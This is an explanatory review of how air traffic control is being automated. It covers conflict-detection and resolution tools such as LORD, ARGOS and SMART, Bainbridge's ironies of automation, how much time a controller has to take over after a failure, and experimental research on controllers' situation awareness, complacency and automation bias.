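# Automation of air traffic control and the loss of human skill

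## What controllers do and how much of it is automated

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart and moving in good order from the ground, mostly by talking to pilots over the radio. Engineers have tried for more than fifty years to automate parts of this work, and control rooms now depend on software that displays flight data, predicts where aircraft will be and warns when two of them may come too close. Some service providers also want software to instruct aircraft by itself. They usually plan to keep a licensed controller on duty to take over when the software fails or cannot handle a situation.

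Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out the weakness of relying on people to back up automation. The better the automation works, the less practice the human gets, and the harder the cases left for the human to handle. This problem is awkward in air traffic control because nobody can stop the traffic while the controller works out what is going on. How serious it is depends on what controllers do and how much of that work software already does.

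### Sectors, clearances and handovers

Each service provider divides its airspace into sectors, which are blocks with horizontal and vertical limits, and assigns one controller or a small team to each. Tower controllers look after runways and their surroundings. En-route controllers, who provide most of the examples here, handle aircraft climbing, cruising or descending between airports. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists their duties as maintaining separation, sequencing traffic and coordinating handovers.

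Controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to climb to a certain level, turn onto a heading or fly straight to a point. Pilots must follow them. Before an aircraft leaves a sector, its controller must agree with the next sector's controller where it will cross the boundary and at what level. In a busy sector, controllers therefore have to manage the aircraft on the radar screen and their agreements with neighbouring sectors at the same time.

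For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed this work in two British operations rooms and interviewed the controllers. Controllers there belong to watches, groups that regularly share shifts. During a shift, one member may control the aircraft in a sector while another, the planner, arranges the movement of traffic between adjacent sectors. Traffic differs so much between sectors that controllers must train and qualify on each one before working it. In the UK, they must also spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep that qualification.

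Much of the teamwork between controllers never appears on a screen. Controllers who know a colleague's style well agree handovers implicitly and use shortcuts that save aircraft time and fuel. They state their intentions explicitly and work more formally with a newly qualified colleague. They also monitor how busy the others are. Software that took over a sector would have to replace this teamwork too, or the people working alongside the software would have to learn to do without it.

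### The separation minimum and ensured separation

In the en-route examples used here, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. This is called the separation minimum, and a predicted breach of it is called a conflict.

Instructors ask more of a trainee than keeping to the minimum, however. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first course for en-route controllers at NATS, the main British service provider. The course lasts five months and combines classroom work with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Someone plays the pilots, and students record instructions on paper strips. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Under safety, they teach ensured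 separation, a method meant to keep aircraft apart even if the controller issues no further instruction.

The course material gives the example of two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666, whose paths could bring them together. At first, neither sideways nor vertical separation between them is certain. The controller clears BAW123 to climb, but only to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666. If the radio failed a second later, BAW123 would level off there and the two would pass safely. To let BAW123 climb higher, the controller can first turn AEU666 so that it passes behind BAW123.

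A controller might clear BAW123 to climb straight through another aircraft's level because the forecast shows it will be well clear in time. The separation minimum may hold throughout, but the plan depends on the climb rate, the wind and how promptly the pilot responds. NATS instructors count this as a fault even when no harm results, and they marked down two experimental AI agents for it although the agents had kept every aircraft apart.

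When control is interrupted, ensured separation gives whoever takes over some time to act, though only until an aircraft reaches the next boundary or crossing path. Software that maintained the minimum separation through precise prediction alone could leave that person without this time.

### From displaying data to acting on it

The simplest tools display information. For decades controllers tracked each flight on a strip of paper, and many still do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, reported in *Duffy Debuts DCA's Upgrade from Paper to Electronic Flight Strips* (2026) that Reagan National Airport in Washington was one of only 15 airports in the country to have switched to electronic strips. An electronic strip holds the same facts as a paper one, and the controller still makes every judgement.

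The next step is to predict where aircraft will be. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes a medium-term conflict detection tool that shades out some of the aircraft on the screen by preset criteria and projects the future positions of the rest. The software then compares the projected paths and flags pairs of aircraft that may come too close. The tools that Procter and Rouncefield saw in use for upper airspace work out conflicts from the clearances that controllers have issued, so a warning can be wrong if a pilot misunderstands a clearance.

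Controllers are trained never to rely on a tool alone, and they learn from experience and from each other which cases need a second look. Even so, Procter and Rouncefield conclude that nobody could manage present traffic without such tools. Controllers no longer work sectors entirely by hand at busy hours, which complicates any talk of returning to manual control.

Automation that suggests solutions is a bigger step than automation that warns of problems, and it has developed slowly. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* describes two services, What-if and What-else, that let a controller examine possible clearances before giving one. Researchers tested them in simulations and in a shadow-mode trial, which ran alongside real traffic without affecting it. A more ambitious assistant, which helps resolve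 conflicts, was tested with eight controllers in a French test room, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

One tool of this kind is in daily use. In March 2024 the Maastricht centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, introduced software called LORD. The centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but left the controller to work out how to resolve them. LORD shows the complete range of safe and unsafe actions, and the controller picks one, according to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers developed the idea. Maastricht handles up to 5,500 flights a day in some of Europe's busiest airspace.

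Beyond suggestion lies action, where software issues the clearance itself. That is the aim of ARGOS, also from Maastricht, and it remains an aim.

### A scale for how much the machine decides

The word "automated" applies to all of these tools, so it is not very informative. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study by an American expert panel, used a ten-level scale for the automation of decisions and actions. The right-hand column below shows where current and planned tools fall on this scale.

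| Level | What the computer does | Tools for separating aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision; the person decides and acts | Electronic strips, path prediction, conflict warnings |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | LORD |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | ARGOS, when proposing the best solutions |
| 4 | Suggests one option | ARGOS, if it proposes only one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | None in use |
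| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | None in use |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | ARGOS as planned for simple traffic, at the least |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | ARGOS as planned, on a stricter reading |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | None |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person | None |

Level 1 looks crowded because the scale does not cover the gathering and processing of data, for which the panel used a separate scale. On that scale, paper strips rank low, and a tool that filters traffic and computes the time until two aircraft meet ranks much higher. A controller can therefore rely heavily on software while still making every decision. The panel also called its levels qualitative and relative, so the gap between 4 and 5 need not equal the gap between 7 and 8.

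The panel argued that tasks with a lot of uncertainty should stay at the lower levels of automation. It contrasted an automated handoff of an aircraft to the next controller, which has a predictable result and low risk, with a clearance that software sends to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly.

### Planning the flow is a different job from separating aircraft

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is the most publicised AI system in American air traffic control. Its users are traffic managers, who watch for congestion and bad weather across many sectors, according to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). It combines about 200 streams of data but does not separate aircraft. It went into use on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington), as AirPro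 News reported in *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (2026).

The FAA awarded the $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026. The FAA's announcement, *Modern Skies* (2026), describes software that compares airline schedules, weather and airport capacity and helps adjust routes and departure times before aircraft take off, sometimes weeks or months ahead. Alaska Airlines already uses a related product from the same company, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*. It suggests more efficient routes to dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights, and the dispatchers decide. Kavi and Demirjian (2026), in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, give 2028 as the target for nationwide use of SMART. Whether SMART has been tested adequately is disputed.

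The FAA advertises that SMART will find "potential conflicts before they occur". Here "conflicts" mostly means clashes of schedule and capacity, such as too many flights due at one airport in the same hour, not two aircraft about to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a planning layer that leaves controllers responsible for separation.

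SMART would sit around level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale, since it recommends when a flight should leave and by what route. If it broke down before departure, aircraft would wait at their gates and passengers would be late. If software that separates aircraft failed, they would be left converging in the air, and the controller taking over would have minutes to separate them. SMART could still affect that controller indirectly, because one of its purposes is to fit more flights into the available airspace.

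### ARGOS and the position at the end of 2026

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system anywhere automates the controller's decisions on minute-by-minute separation. They added that current tools predict paths and identify conflicts but don't suggest what to do. LORD is an exception to the latter claim because by then it had been showing controllers at Maastricht their options for almost two years, though it still left the decision to them.

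The most likely exception to that first statement is ARGOS. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would display conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) traces the project to a wish to run control between one and three in the morning, when traffic is light.

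In the 2023 slides *Advanced Automation in ATC at Eurocontrol Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx compares two routes to full automation. The first is to automate more and more functions in all kinds of traffic, which Hendrickx considers inevitably leads through a stage where software makes most decisions and people monitor it. Maastricht chose the second, which is to automate simple traffic completely, support controllers in complex traffic, and widen the simple category over time. The reasons given include less routine work, less stress with more traffic, and more hours free for simulator training.

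The design's safety margins grow with how far ahead the system predicts. Hendrickx lists 5 nautical miles between aircraft now, 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes. The 2019 version used only 5.5 and 6.5 for the two forecasts, so the designers evidently decided they needed more room. A wider margin absorbs some prediction errors, but it is not the same as the NATS requirement that a plan stay safe without further instructions.

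Maastricht's approach reduces the time controllers spend monitoring, but they may still have to take over. According to the 2019 slides, in simple traffic the controller would be "barely in the loop" and unaware of some decisions. The prototype would answer questions, such as why an aircraft has not yet started to climb, which is close to level 8 in the table. The slides also say that ARGOS will be able to bring the controller back into the loop if necessary. Whether any system can do this is the central question, and the slides present no test of it.

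ARGOS had reached prototype version 2.19 by 2023. Carvell and colleagues found that it was not yet in operation in January 2026, and that it uses heuristics (hand-made rules of thumb) instead of recent AI methods. Nobody has announced live use since then. Procter and Rouncefield, also writing in 2026, still treat the details of deploying AI agents in control rooms as unspecified.

They sketch two likely ways of pairing a controller with an agent. The controller could supervise an agent that controls the sector, and intervene when its proposed action looks wrong. Or the controller could keep controlling the sector and accept or reject each of the agent's recommendations. Advice falls at levels 4 and 5, and supervision starts at about level 6, where the agent acts unless the controller objects. Both arrangements keep "a human in the loop", but a controller who receives advice still practises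 the job every few seconds, while one who supervises may go a whole shift without doing so.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was writing about supervision. She argues that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

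Taking over requires skill, and skill fades when people do not use it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while beginners overshot and made it oscillate. After a long time watching an automatic system, an expert may have become a beginner again. Knowledge suffers too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

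When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has had little practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors will not have.

An operator taking over also needs to know the state of the process at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who has to take over at once can act only on very little information.

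Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems, but somebody must notice when an alarm fails. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

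This argument is reasoning supported by studies of other jobs, and it includes no measurements of air traffic controllers. It applies more strongly at the levels of the scale where software chooses and acts. A controller who receives a conflict warning still has to find the solution and speak the clearance, and so keeps practising most of the work. Bainbridge excluded processes that can be shut down quickly and cheaply, for which automatic shutdown is the obvious solution. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that has to be stabilised instead.

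### Four separate obstacles

The example of BAW123 and AEU666 helps to separate the four difficulties in this argument. Suppose software has been controlling both aircraft, has cleared BAW123 to climb towards AEU666's level, and then stops working.

Time is how many seconds or minutes remain before the two aircraft breach the minimum, compared with how long the controller needs to respond. A 1998 model from the National Research Council uses that comparison to measure safety. The traffic determines how much time remains before the breach, however good the controller is. Awareness is the controller's knowledge that AEU666 is there and of where both aircraft are going. A person can lose that awareness within minutes of ceasing to follow the traffic, and can regain it by looking again if there is time.

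Skill is the ability to see that turning AEU666 behind another aircraft will solve the problem, and to give the instruction promptly and correctly. It fades over weeks, months or years, and only practice restores it. Opacity is a property of the software. The controller may be unable to tell why the software selected a particular climb, whether it has stopped working, or whether its last clearance reached the pilot.

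Lost skill and lost awareness of the current traffic need different remedies. Simulator training can maintain a controller's ability to resolve conflicts, and a good display can show where the aircraft are, but neither replaces the other. Even a controller who worked the same sector by hand an hour earlier, and who still has the skill and remembers most of the traffic, could lose half a minute finding out what instructions the software has already sent to an aircraft.

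## How much time a takeover needs and how much the traffic leaves

Automation can change two quantities in the National Research Council panel's 1998 model of failure recovery: the time available before aircraft lose separation, and the time required for controllers to make the traffic safe again.

### The 1998 failure-recovery model

The model starts with capacity, because service providers mostly automate to handle more aircraft. Higher capacity often means denser traffic, but software that only evens out local bunches can raise capacity without raising overall density. Where density rises, aircraft are closer together when a failure occurs, so controllers have less time. They also have fewer solutions, or in the extreme case none, because other aircraft occupy the levels and headings they would like to use.

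Automation can also lengthen the time a controller needs to take over. It lets aircraft leave the standard routes and fly paths that suit them individually, which makes the traffic more complex and more varied from day to day. Complex, dense traffic is harder to keep track of, and controllers who have lost track of it take longer to respond. Controllers whose skills have faded also take longer, although the panel noted that how much skill controllers had lost was not well known.

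The panel's graph shows the time required rising with the level of automation and the time available falling, so the margin between them shrinks. The panel had no measurements behind the graph and called the rising curve "plausible, but hypothetical". Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a Eurocontrol report on failures in air traffic management, repeated the trade-off six years later, still as a hypothesis. Subotic, Schuster and colleagues (2014), in *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control*, set out to quantify the conditions surrounding a recovery, not the two curves. Other researchers have timed parts of the response, and their results only partly fit the model.

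### From the failure to the aircraft's response

*A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* (Krauth and colleagues, 2026) divides the response to a conflict into the controller's time to issue an instruction, the pilot's time to start the manoeuvre, and the time the manoeuvre takes. In a takeover, the controller first has to notice that the software has failed and then find out exactly what has stopped working.

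How long a controller takes to notice a failure depends on the equipment. In one control room that Shorrock and Straeter visited, a yellow cross appears over the radar picture when it freezes. A dead radio may go unnoticed until the controller tries to speak. Experiencing one failure does not necessarily help controllers notice the next. General Aviation News (2009) described an experiment by the psychologist Arathi Sethumadhavan in which groups with more automation were slower to detect a second failure.

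Controllers leave the repair to engineers, but they need to know which information they can still trust. They may also have to decide whether to take over, because some faults clear by themselves. One European centre waits six minutes after losing its flight-plan data before it declares manual operations. During that time, its controllers can still see aircraft on radar and talk to the pilots. That wait would be too long if the failed software had been issuing the clearances.

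The next steps are rebuilding a mental picture of the traffic, choosing a solution and issuing the clearance. The best measurements of these steps come from a 2015 NASA simulation in which eight retired American controllers each worked a high-altitude sector alone, with traffic peaking at 18 or 22 aircraft. In one condition, they watched the traffic for conflicts as usual. In the other, the screen hid every aircraft until software detected a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the conflicting pair highlighted.

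The model predicts that controllers who had seen nothing beforehand would be slower. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) reports that in hour-long runs these controllers took 43 to 47 seconds on average from detection to clearance, against 66 to 70 seconds for controllers who had watched throughout, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) pooled these runs with shorter ones and got a result closer to the model's prediction. Controllers who had watched the traffic issued a clearance within 30 seconds in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for those who had not. Those shares were lower when one of the aircraft was climbing or descending, at 43% and 36%.

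These times include more than thinking. Controllers who had been watching marked a conflict with a keyboard entry, which they could forget to make promptly, and they sometimes delayed a clearance to fit it into a larger plan. Those who had not been watching sometimes faced a mess of overlapping labels when the traffic appeared. They were rarely in a hurry, however, and issued few clearances with less than 200 seconds left, so they might well have been quicker in an emergency. But working software had already found the conflict for them, and a controller taking over from failed software may have to find it unaided.

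### Two aircraft head-on

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, at 480 knots each, and are 40 nautical miles apart when the software controlling them stops. They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute, so they would be 5 miles apart after about 131 seconds and would meet 19 seconds later. Collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpits might still prevent a crash, but the controller would already have lost separation.

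The controller decides to send one aircraft down 1,000 feet. The table gives a possible time budget, but only the third line is based on measurement.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the software has stopped | 5 | Assumed, with a clear alarm |
| Finding out what has failed | 15 | Assumed |
| Rebuilding the picture, choosing a solution, issuing the clearance | 45 | Rounded mean for hidden traffic from Mercer and colleagues |
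| Pilot's reply and reaction | 10 | Assumed |
| Descending 1,000 feet | 30 | Assumed rate of 2,000 feet a minute |
| **Total** | **105** | |

The descent finishes with 26 seconds to spare. If the aircraft had been 30 miles apart when the software stopped, the controller would have had 94 seconds, and the descent would have finished 11 seconds too late.

The choice of solution matters as much as the distance. If a third aircraft occupies the level below, the controller might turn one of the pair 30 degrees instead. Because both fly at the same speed, they will then pass at a distance of sin 15°, or about 0.26, times the gap between them at the turn. To pass 5 miles apart they need a gap of at least 19.3 miles, and the gap shrinks to that 78 seconds after the failure. Because an airliner takes time to turn, at an assumed one degree a second, it has to start about 15 seconds earlier, at 63 seconds.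 With the times in the table it starts at 75 seconds, and the two aircraft pass about 4 miles apart, which breaches the 5-mile minimum.

Average response times can mislead. In the hour-long NASA runs with hidden traffic, about half the clearances came within 30 seconds, well below the mean of roughly 45. With 30 seconds in the third line, the turn starts at 60 seconds and just succeeds, but if the controller needs a minute, it fails by a wide margin. The National Research Council panel warned policy makers that a model built on median response times can have very different implications from one built on the longest times. It also asked for studies of how people respond to improbable emergencies, and of how far simulator results apply to real operations, since people in an experiment know that something may go wrong.

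### More aircraft, more pairs

The controller in the example had one conflict and knew which one it was. After a real failure, somebody also has to check the rest of the sector for conflicts. Among *n* aircraft there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 12 aircraft to 18 more than doubles the number of pairs, from 66 to 153. At the NASA study's busier peak of 22 aircraft, there were 231 pairs.

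Controllers can rule out most pairs at a glance because the aircraft are at different levels or flying apart, so the work of checking probably grows more slowly than the number of pairs. But if every pair has the same chance of being in conflict, the expected number of conflicts rises in proportion to the number of pairs. A controller working alone also has to speak the clearances one after another. Four conflicts at 45 seconds each would take three minutes, which is longer than the head-on pair has.

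*Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which eight staff members and students supervised software that controlled a whole sector, with about 12 aircraft in it at a time. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the software switched off, and the participants had to control the traffic themselves, with four conflicts still to come. Their reported workload jumped, but no aircraft lost separation.

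This shows that people can take over from full automation in favourable conditions. The participants knew a failure could happen, and an alarm told them when it did. All aircraft flew at one level, and participants changed headings and speeds with a mouse, without speaking to pilots. However, the simulation ran at double speed, which made the test harder, and none of the participants were professional controllers, who might have done better. Kim and colleagues did not report how long participants took to regain control, so the result can't be used to estimate how much time a takeover needs.

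Real control rooms also have colleagues who can help. The panel listed teamwork among the things that affect the time required, along with individual skill, the complexity of the problem and whether anyone expected the failure. In its earlier report, published by National Academies Press, the panel wrote that spare equipment and smooth communication had generally allowed the American system to recover from failures without an accident. A planner who takes over the telephone calls to neighbouring sectors gives the controller more time for the aircraft, but can help less if the planner was relying on the same failed software.

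### What makes a failure easier or harder to handle

An abrupt failure gives the controller no time to prepare, but it is easy to notice. A gradual one, such as a radar slowly losing resolution, can go unnoticed for a long time. The panel gives the example of a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without an obvious sign and took it slowly off course. The crew did not check the other sources that would have shown the error. Intermittent faults are hard to confirm because they may have disappeared by the time anyone checks.

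Software that keeps running with wrong data may be more dangerous than software that stops. Shorrock and Straeter compare a broken strip printer, which plainly produces no strips, with an electronic strip that shows believable but false information. Controllers they interviewed had seen the labels of two aircraft swap places on the radar screen. A controller might discover this only when the wrong aircraft appears to follow an instruction. In the head-on example, the whole 131 seconds could pass before the controller noticed such a fault and began to take over. Shorrock and Straeter expected subtle faults to make up a growing share of failures as centres relied on more software and duplicated more of their hardware.

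The number of faults matters too. A power cut can stop several systems at once, but those failures share one cause. Two unrelated faults at the same time are very rare and much harder to diagnose, partly because nobody expects them.

The time available also depends on how much traffic there is. One European centre lost all its radar for 100 seconds early in the morning. It did not restrict traffic, and nobody filed an incident report. The same 100 seconds would have used up most of the time in the head-on example. This supports Maastricht's plan to begin full automation at night, when there are few aircraft to take over. In a busy sector, stopping new arrivals keeps the problem from growing, but the controller must still separate the aircraft already there. Controllers' knowledge of aircraft positions can also become less accurate as a failure goes on, as it did in a simulation of radar failures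 in London airspace that Shorrock and Straeter describe.

### When automation makes recovery faster

The panel did not assume that automation always slows a takeover. Software that reduces an excessive workload leaves controllers more attention for following the traffic. A display that projects flight paths may weaken their ability to work out future positions in their heads, but it may also make them better at solving conflicts, enough to raise their overall ability.

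The NASA results partly fit this idea. Controllers who saw traffic only when there was a conflict rated their workload at about 2 on a six-point scale, compared with nearly 3 for those who watched throughout, and in the hour-long runs they were no slower to act. But the speed of recovery depends heavily on which part of the job the software takes. In laboratory experiments that Shorrock and Straeter review, people recovered fastest when they had been making the decisions and the software only carried them out, and slowest when the software had been making the decisions.

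A helpful display also has to keep working during the failure. At one centre, controllers who lose the combined picture from several radars can continue with a single radar. But until engineers restore the full service, they work without the short-term conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close.

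## Losing track of the traffic while automation runs

A controller can lose track of the traffic within a single shift without losing any skill. Controllers call their knowledge of the traffic "the picture", and researchers call it situation awareness. Many researchers follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A person who lacks situation awareness because automation has been doing the work is "out of the loop".

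In the earlier example of BAW123 and AEU666, if software issues the clearances, the controller can lose track of the traffic in several ways. The controller may have no memory of AEU666 because the software made every decision about it. Or the controller may know about AEU666 but not have looked at its label for ten minutes, since the software has been right all week. This is complacency, which means checking automation too little because it has usually been right. Or the software may propose a climb through AEU666's level, and the controller may approve it. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

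These failings need different remedies, although they often occur together and experiments cannot always distinguish them. A controller who carefully checks every proposal may still have a poor picture, because checking a solution takes less thought about the traffic than finding one.

### People remember what they decide

The classic experiment comes from outside air traffic control. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task and help from an expert system, which is software that draws conclusions from coded rules. They varied how much control the students kept. When the expert system failed, students with poor situation awareness were also slow to decide, and those who had kept more control had lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive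 processing, in which the students saw the information but did not have to do anything with it.

People remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) applies this to automation: "if you don't act, you can't remember". To turn flight AEU666, a controller has to find it, judge its path and pick a heading, and will probably remember the turn. The controller doesn't need to do any of these things when watching software make the same turn.

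Later experiments had mixed results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber split a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and automated these parts in different combinations. Willems and Heiney review this work in a study for the FAA, *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (2002). They report that people recovered better from failures when they had still helped carry out the task, and worse when the automation had let them queue up targets far in advance. But awareness was better, and workload lower, at some of the higher levels of automation.

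That last result fits poorly with the simple idea that each decision given to a machine reduces awareness. The result on recovery is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory work that Shorrock and Straeter reviewed, in which people did best when they made the decisions and software carried them out. Both sets of findings suggest that taking some active part in the work helps, but they differ on which part.

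For air traffic, Sethumadhavan's experiment is more direct. Wood (2009), in *Less automation better for controllers*, describes how Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator and gave them one of four kinds of help:

| Group | What the automation did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Colour-coded the aircraft's altitudes |
| 2 | Highlighted possible collisions |
| 3 | Recommended ways to avoid them |
| 4 | Resolved them by itself |

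The simulation froze at random moments, and participants had to recall each aircraft's position, altitude, heading, destination and call sign. The group with colour-coding did far better than the other three. When the automation failed, participants who had worked with more of it were also less able to detect collisions.

The gap in memory appeared between the first group and the second, where the software began to look for conflicts but did not yet choose solutions. If the same is true of licensed controllers, the conflict warnings that control rooms already depend on somewhat reduce their awareness of traffic. This may not be the case, because people who have just learned a simulator have little reason to look at aircraft that the software has not highlighted, whereas controllers habitually scan the screen, must keep agreements with neighbouring sectors and could lose their licences.

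### Checking too little

The American study *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed scheme in which pilots would share decisions with controllers on the ground. Software warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the software was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second it was inaccurate, and they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they had no software to help them.

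This is among the clearest evidence that experience does not protect people. The controllers found conflicts better by hand in the same simulation, so lost skill cannot explain the result. However, the experiment concerned a missed warning. The controllers were still directing the traffic themselves and did not have to take over a sector that software had been running.

In the other study, Willems and Heiney's own, sixteen certified controllers from American en-route centres worked light and heavy traffic with paper strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a fuller tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out a plan before using it. Each controller worked both positions in a sector team: the radar side, which directs the aircraft, and the data side, which assists. Willems and Heiney measured the controllers' awareness by questioning them, tracked their eye movements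 and had an expert observe them.

Awareness generally fell as automation increased, though unevenly, and on some measures the controllers did worst with the intermediate tool. One reason may be that, as eye tracking showed, the data-side controller looked less at the radar and more at the new tool when there was more automation. In heavy traffic the radar side needed help and pulled the data-side controller back to the radar, so the tool was likely to go unused when it had the most to do. The controllers also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, although its calculations had not changed.

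So a tool can draw a controller's eyes away from the aircraft even when the controller isn't complacent. The controllers in this study were new to the tool and found the automated runs harder and less realistic. They also reported a higher workload with more automation, the opposite of what Metzger and Parasuraman found with their reliable aid. Practice might have reduced these problems. Where the expert saw a difference in performance, the controllers did better in the more automated runs. The study shows that controllers can lose awareness while still working well, but the researchers compared only working tools, so they did not measure how much the lost awareness would have mattered if a tool had failed.

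Trust can change during a shift too. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants accepted aircraft into a simulated sector and handed them off while imperfect software detected and resolved conflicts. Occasionally the software missed a conflict and the participant had to step in. Between these failures, participants rated their trust in the automation, their fatigue and their workload.

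The analysis compared each participant with themselves at other moments. When a participant's trust rose above its usual level, their next response to a missed conflict was slower, but only among people whose trust was average or high to begin with. This pattern fits complacency well. Workload made no difference, so a supervisor who monitored only workload, which many designers of automation worry about, would have missed the danger. Among participants who were generally less tired than the rest, becoming somewhat more tired unexpectedly went with faster responses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that future systems could use such ratings to spot when a person is poorly placed to take over.

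### Following wrong advice

Unlike complacency, which leads people to look too seldom, automation bias can affect someone who is looking straight at the advice. Willems and Heiney, drawing on work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, write that a controller may use a decision aid as a mental short cut, accepting its advice without analysing the situation and discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice. Overlooking the conflict, as Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did, is closer to an error of omission.

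As tools begin to propose clearances, controllers become more likely to make errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice. For example, an aid might advise a climb that avoids one aircraft but puts the climbing aircraft in the path of another. In an experiment that Wickens describes, people with experience of air traffic control performed worse when the aid first failed in this way than when its advice was correct, but a display of the aircraft's heights made the drop in performance much smaller.

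Rejecting advice too readily is also a mistake. A controller who doubts a good tool repeats its work by hand, and Willems and Heiney note that comparing the machine's answer with one's own takes time, particularly when the information is ambiguous. A controller taking over from the automation may not have that time. Controllers need to match their trust to the tool's reliability in the case at hand, which is hard when the tool is almost always right.

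In a widely cited 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. On their account, complacency has little to do with laziness. A controller with a telephone call to answer and two aircraft to hand over will take attention away from reliable software because it seems to need the least.

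### The lumberjack account

More automation might help more while it works and do more harm when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 response to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their earlier test of the effect, a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments.

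Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA" in the title). The degree goes up when the machine does more of a given stage of the work, and also when it moves on to a later stage. There are four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the analysts worked with rank order. In each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Then they measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties this is

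τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three conditions make three pairs. τ is 1 if performance improves at each step of automation and −1 if it gets worse at each step.

| Measure | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

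The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. Five of nine experiments showed harm after a breakdown. Of eleven experiments on awareness, five showed a loss, four no effect and two a gain, and the average only just reached statistical significance. Tau does not measure the size of an effect. A value of −0.34 means more automation tended to go with worse recovery, but the extra delay could be two seconds or forty.

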